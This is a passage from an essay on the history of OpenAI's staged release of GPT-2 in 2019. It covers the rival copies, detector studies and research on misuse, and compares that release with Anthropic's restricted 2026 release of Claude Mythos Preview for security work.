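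Someone can be sincerely cautious and still seek attention deliberately, since believing that others are ignoring a coming danger is a good reason to seek it. Zelikman openly defended the drama under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He thought that plainly refusing to release the model had more emotional force than promising to wait for better laws, which would sound like a threat. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to want attention, and its February announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

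The evidence is against Lipton if "PR stunt" means that OpenAI invented a fear to promote its model. His argument that publicity was the wrong way to start a serious discussion is stronger. The Next Web observed that researchers ended up arguing about exaggerated coverage instead of how to detect fake text or when to release a model. Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell explained OpenAI's position on an hour-long panel, but few people who saw the headlines were likely to watch it.

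Some serious discussion did follow in March, when OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests discussed whether corporate laboratories should check for malicious uses before publishing. They did not agree, but one senior figure at a major laboratory left keen to look into adding such a check. A quieter announcement might have led to the same dinner. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

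### Clark's verdict in 2024

Five years later Clark (2024), by then at Anthropic, another AI company, assessed what OpenAI had got right and wrong in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He found that all the misuses OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The harm had been less significant than he and his colleagues expected, at least up to 2024. The most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade text to make money online, which they had not listed.

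Clark thought that OpenAI had imagined the wrong user. It had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills and resources. The more annoying uses spread once products such as ChatGPT had made the technology very simple to use. This weakens the argument about buying time, because many of the people a delay would have stopped in 2019 could not have done much with the weights anyway. Clark also conceded a point close to EFF's complaint about evidence, that OpenAI had studied fake news articles but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

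He suspected that the slow release had provoked other groups into building and publishing similar models to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer copies would have been made if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2. Leahy's attraction to something forbidden fits this account. But the comparison is a little odd, since people have much less reason to copy a model they can download. It would be fairer to ask whether OpenAI could have provoked fewer people by withholding GPT-2 quietly.

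Clark's firmest conclusion was that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee what others will do with it, but have a poor record of predicting when it will happen, on what scale and how badly. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses such a forecast to justify restrictions now. He also made a rough and deliberately cautious estimate that training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, a 200-fold fall, and he did not believe that anyone could control a technology that became cheaper at that rate.

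Acting early was less of a mistake if the purpose was practice. Cameron had told Shevlane that OpenAI wanted to start changing publication norms while the effort still seemed like "a big joke", because in five years it would be very important. By 2024, Clark had become wary of stronger measures, such as requiring a licence to develop AI systems. He still supported a recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement that governments should track the abilities of AI systems and their effects on society, which he thought would be useful however quickly the technology developed.

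## What happened before and after the full release

Lipton expected other laboratories to produce something like GPT-2 in "a month or two". At least one team built a copy in about two months, but six months passed before anyone released a full-sized equivalent for public download. Whether that delay did any good depends partly on whether people would have misused the model in the meantime, which is much harder to establish.

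### The copies

The table lists four models that other groups announced in 2019, each about as large as the full GPT-2 or larger. It leaves out Leahy's June copy of GPT-2, which produced far worse text than the original.

| Model | Makers | Parameters | Announced | What the public could download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | 1.5 billion | late May | training code and smaller versions; the largest version from September |
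| Megatron | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | August | code only |
| OpenGPT-2 | Brown University | 1.5 billion | 22 August | the weights |
| CTRL | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | September | the weights |

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover to study fake news from a forger's point of view. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they took GPT-2's design and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Given details such as a headline, a date and a website's name, Grover writes a matching article. A common objection to OpenAI's warning was that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and Grover's use of these details answered it.

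The team then paid people to rate articles for trustworthiness on a scale of 1 to 3, using 100 articles of each kind. Propaganda by human writers scored 2.19 on average, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. For ordinary news, raters still preferred the originals to Grover's versions.

According to Shevlane, training the largest version took two weeks, and the whole project ran from April to late May. Lipton was about right on how long the work would take. But the team started well after OpenAI's announcement and did not publish the largest version when they finished.

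The Grover team didn't guard its model very closely. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, sent it to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, he reported that more than 30 research teams had received it. He put the cost of training at $35,000 and argued that a serious adversary would ignore Grover and train something bigger. The team released the largest version to everyone on 17 September, according to the project notes copied in ecosyste.ms' *Grover*.

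By then a full-sized model was already public. On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet released a full-sized model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language modelling before, released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from Reddit links. On most datasets their model predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had released that week.

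They valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000. Howard had reached the same figure in February, then doubled it to allow for trial and error. But Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had trained ten models, using $500,000 worth of computing in all, and that the first was the best. He also thought a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000.

Salesforce's CTRL followed in September. Users can ask it for a particular style, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. The researchers consulted the Partnership on AI before publishing it but did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

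Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2, and he calls the staged release "a partial success". According to the dates in the table, the public had to wait six months. The lower end of his range better fits a malicious actor who had persuaded Zellers to send them the largest Grover.

Even four months is at least twice Lipton's forecast. But Lipton predicted when other laboratories would have such a model, while Shevlane estimated when anyone could download one. Public copies came later because several groups that could have published one decided against it.

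### Why some groups waited

Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model. It said it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

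NVIDIA's reasons were more commercial. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity. NVIDIA makes its money from processors, so it had more to gain by publishing the code, which makes such models easier to train on its hardware. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* describes a training run on 512 of its processors. Gokaslan thought a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2.

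So these companies helped OpenAI mostly out of courtesy or concern for their reputations. Shevlane argues that corporate laboratories are also better placed to withhold research, because they review papers before publication and their managers can block them. Universities have much less control over what their researchers release. Some companies remained cautious after GPT-2. In early 2020, Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter language model but did not release the weights.

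Google shortened the delay. OpenAI had counted on the cost of training to limit who could copy GPT-2, but Google, which sold cloud computing, gave it free to Leahy and the Brown students through a research programme. Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all used Google's cloud service, as did Leahy. Gokaslan thought Google wanted more papers showing what its chips could do, since for a while they were much easier to use for models of this kind than NVIDIA's. After Leahy attracted attention, the programme's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

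Refusing access also gave researchers a reason to make copies. Gokaslan and Cohen set out to show that OpenAI's approach would fail because GPT-2 was easy to reproduce. Zellers shared EFF's complaint that OpenAI had given journalists better access than researchers, and told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it." These complaints probably shortened the delay, but forgers were still delayed, since publishing the model in February would have given them the original at once.

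A week after OpenGPT-2 came out, MIT Technology Review gathered opinions on the policy, including the mixed verdicts from Huyen and Etzioni described earlier. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because the debate had exposed many details that researchers needed to get right. Cohen thought that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Neither was neutral, since OpenAI belonged to Eckersley's organisation and Cohen had just published a rival copy of the model.

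Some evidence supported Cohen's view. In tests by Zellers and colleagues, a detector built from Grover distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detector built from other models. But the detector that OpenAI published in November is evidence against Cohen's view. OpenAI built it from RoBERTa, a Facebook language model much smaller than the full GPT-2, and trained it on GPT-2's output. A defender could have trained a similar detector on the samples that OpenAI had published in May.

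### What OpenAI and its partners found

When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it published the results of its own research and of studies by outside partners. The fullest account is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report OpenAI had first issued in August and then revised.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2, with about 200 respondents for each. The average scores out of 10 were:

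- 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model released in May;
- 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model released in August;
- 6.91 for the full model.

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI treated this as a reason to publish, since the full model seemed to add little to what people could already download. By the same figures, the August release seems to have been the more important decision, because it raised the public model's score by 0.65 points. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said at the time that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

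Terrorism and extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any had, or that the propaganda would persuade more people than what they already wrote by hand.

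OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector with that catch rate can still be wrong about most of the text it flags. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 public comments, 100 of them written by a program, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human ones (the 100 and the 5% are invented). It will catch 95 machine-written comments and flag 495 written by people, so about five in every six accusations will be false. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the same agency would wrongly flag only about ten comments. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone, and it knew that publishing the detector would help forgers evade it.

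OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing this and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

In late October 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, a Harvard student named Max Weiss showed how easily misuse could go unnoticed. He used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website, where they made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them. When he asked people to tell machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing. Weiss published the study in December, six weeks after OpenAI's findings. His demonstration was almost exactly the kind of astroturfing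 that Zelikman had warned about, and he did not need the full model for it.

OpenAI's failure to find misuse is therefore weak evidence, and it does little to settle the argument with Lipton. There would be little misuse if GPT-2 was an ordinary model that offered forgers little, as Lipton's post suggests, but there might also be little if the full model was dangerous, since OpenAI was withholding it and several other groups were doing the same. A search for misuse in the year after November would have been a better test, although by then forgers could also choose among several other models.

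The final release does not show that withholding the model was a mistake. Someone who waits because they are uncertain should expect to publish if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI's reasons for publishing were mixed. It said that it was completing a planned test of staged release and that the weights would help people detect GPT-2's text. One of its senior staff admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Lipton had argued in February that withholding the model would achieve very little. This was true once anyone could download OpenGPT-2, but that was not until August.

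### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and cut users off. It did not publish GPT-3's weights. Its next open-weight language model after GPT-2 was gpt-oss, released in August 2025.

Other companies also moved away from releasing models in steps. Stability AI tried a form of staged release in 2022, letting people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before it published the weights. As *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes, the weights leaked 12 days later. The usual practice became testing a model, adding safeguards and then putting it on sale.

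Anthropic departed from that practice in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted the model to defensive work on computer security. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access to check important software for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

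Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, was in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model could also write programs that exploited such flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

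OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 wrote well but had to guess what people would do with it, whereas a working exploit leaves much less to guess. There was also some outside evidence that AI tools were getting better at finding security flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated security reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to something he had to take seriously. He was describing AI tools in general, so his account supports that trend more than it supports Anthropic's claims about its own model.

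About two months after the announcement, Anthropic put a version of Mythos with added safeguards on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, took this as proof that the alarm had been marketing. He pointed out that Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had both worked on the GPT-2 announcement, and he accused them of repeating the same tactic, "scare, hype, release," for seven years. He added that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warnings and that the world had not ended.

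Marcus is right about the order of events and about the incentive. But the general release is poor evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic had said in April that it intended to make models of this class widely available once it had tried out the safeguards on a less capable one. OpenAI had made no such promise in February 2019. The two releases also differed in kind, since OpenAI gave away GPT-2's weights permanently, while Anthropic kept the weights and sold access that it could filter or withdraw. The lack of a disaster in two months is as ambiguous as OpenAI's finding in November 2019, because Anthropic had let only selected organisations use the model during that time. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator quoted by The Decoder, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but expected the caution was justified this time.

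The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned to let security professionals apply to a "Cyber Verification Program" after a general release if its safeguards restricted their work.

Lipton had asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding a model that others could soon build. The same question applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale for about two months. Lipton had expected others to need roughly that long to build a copy of GPT-2.

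Defenders could do far more with two months in 2026 than in 2019. EFF had objected then that there was no vendor who could fix believable fake news. OpenBSD and Firefox, by contrast, have developers who can fix the flaws a model finds. Restricting Mythos Preview gave those developers a head start, which is what Howard had in mind when he compared GPT-2 to a newly discovered security flaw.

A head start does not help everyone equally. A fix protects only the users who install it, and the maintainers of a small software project outside Anthropic's programme may never have had the chance to look for flaws in their own code. Attackers might also turn to another company's model. Willison wanted OpenAI to join the effort because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities.
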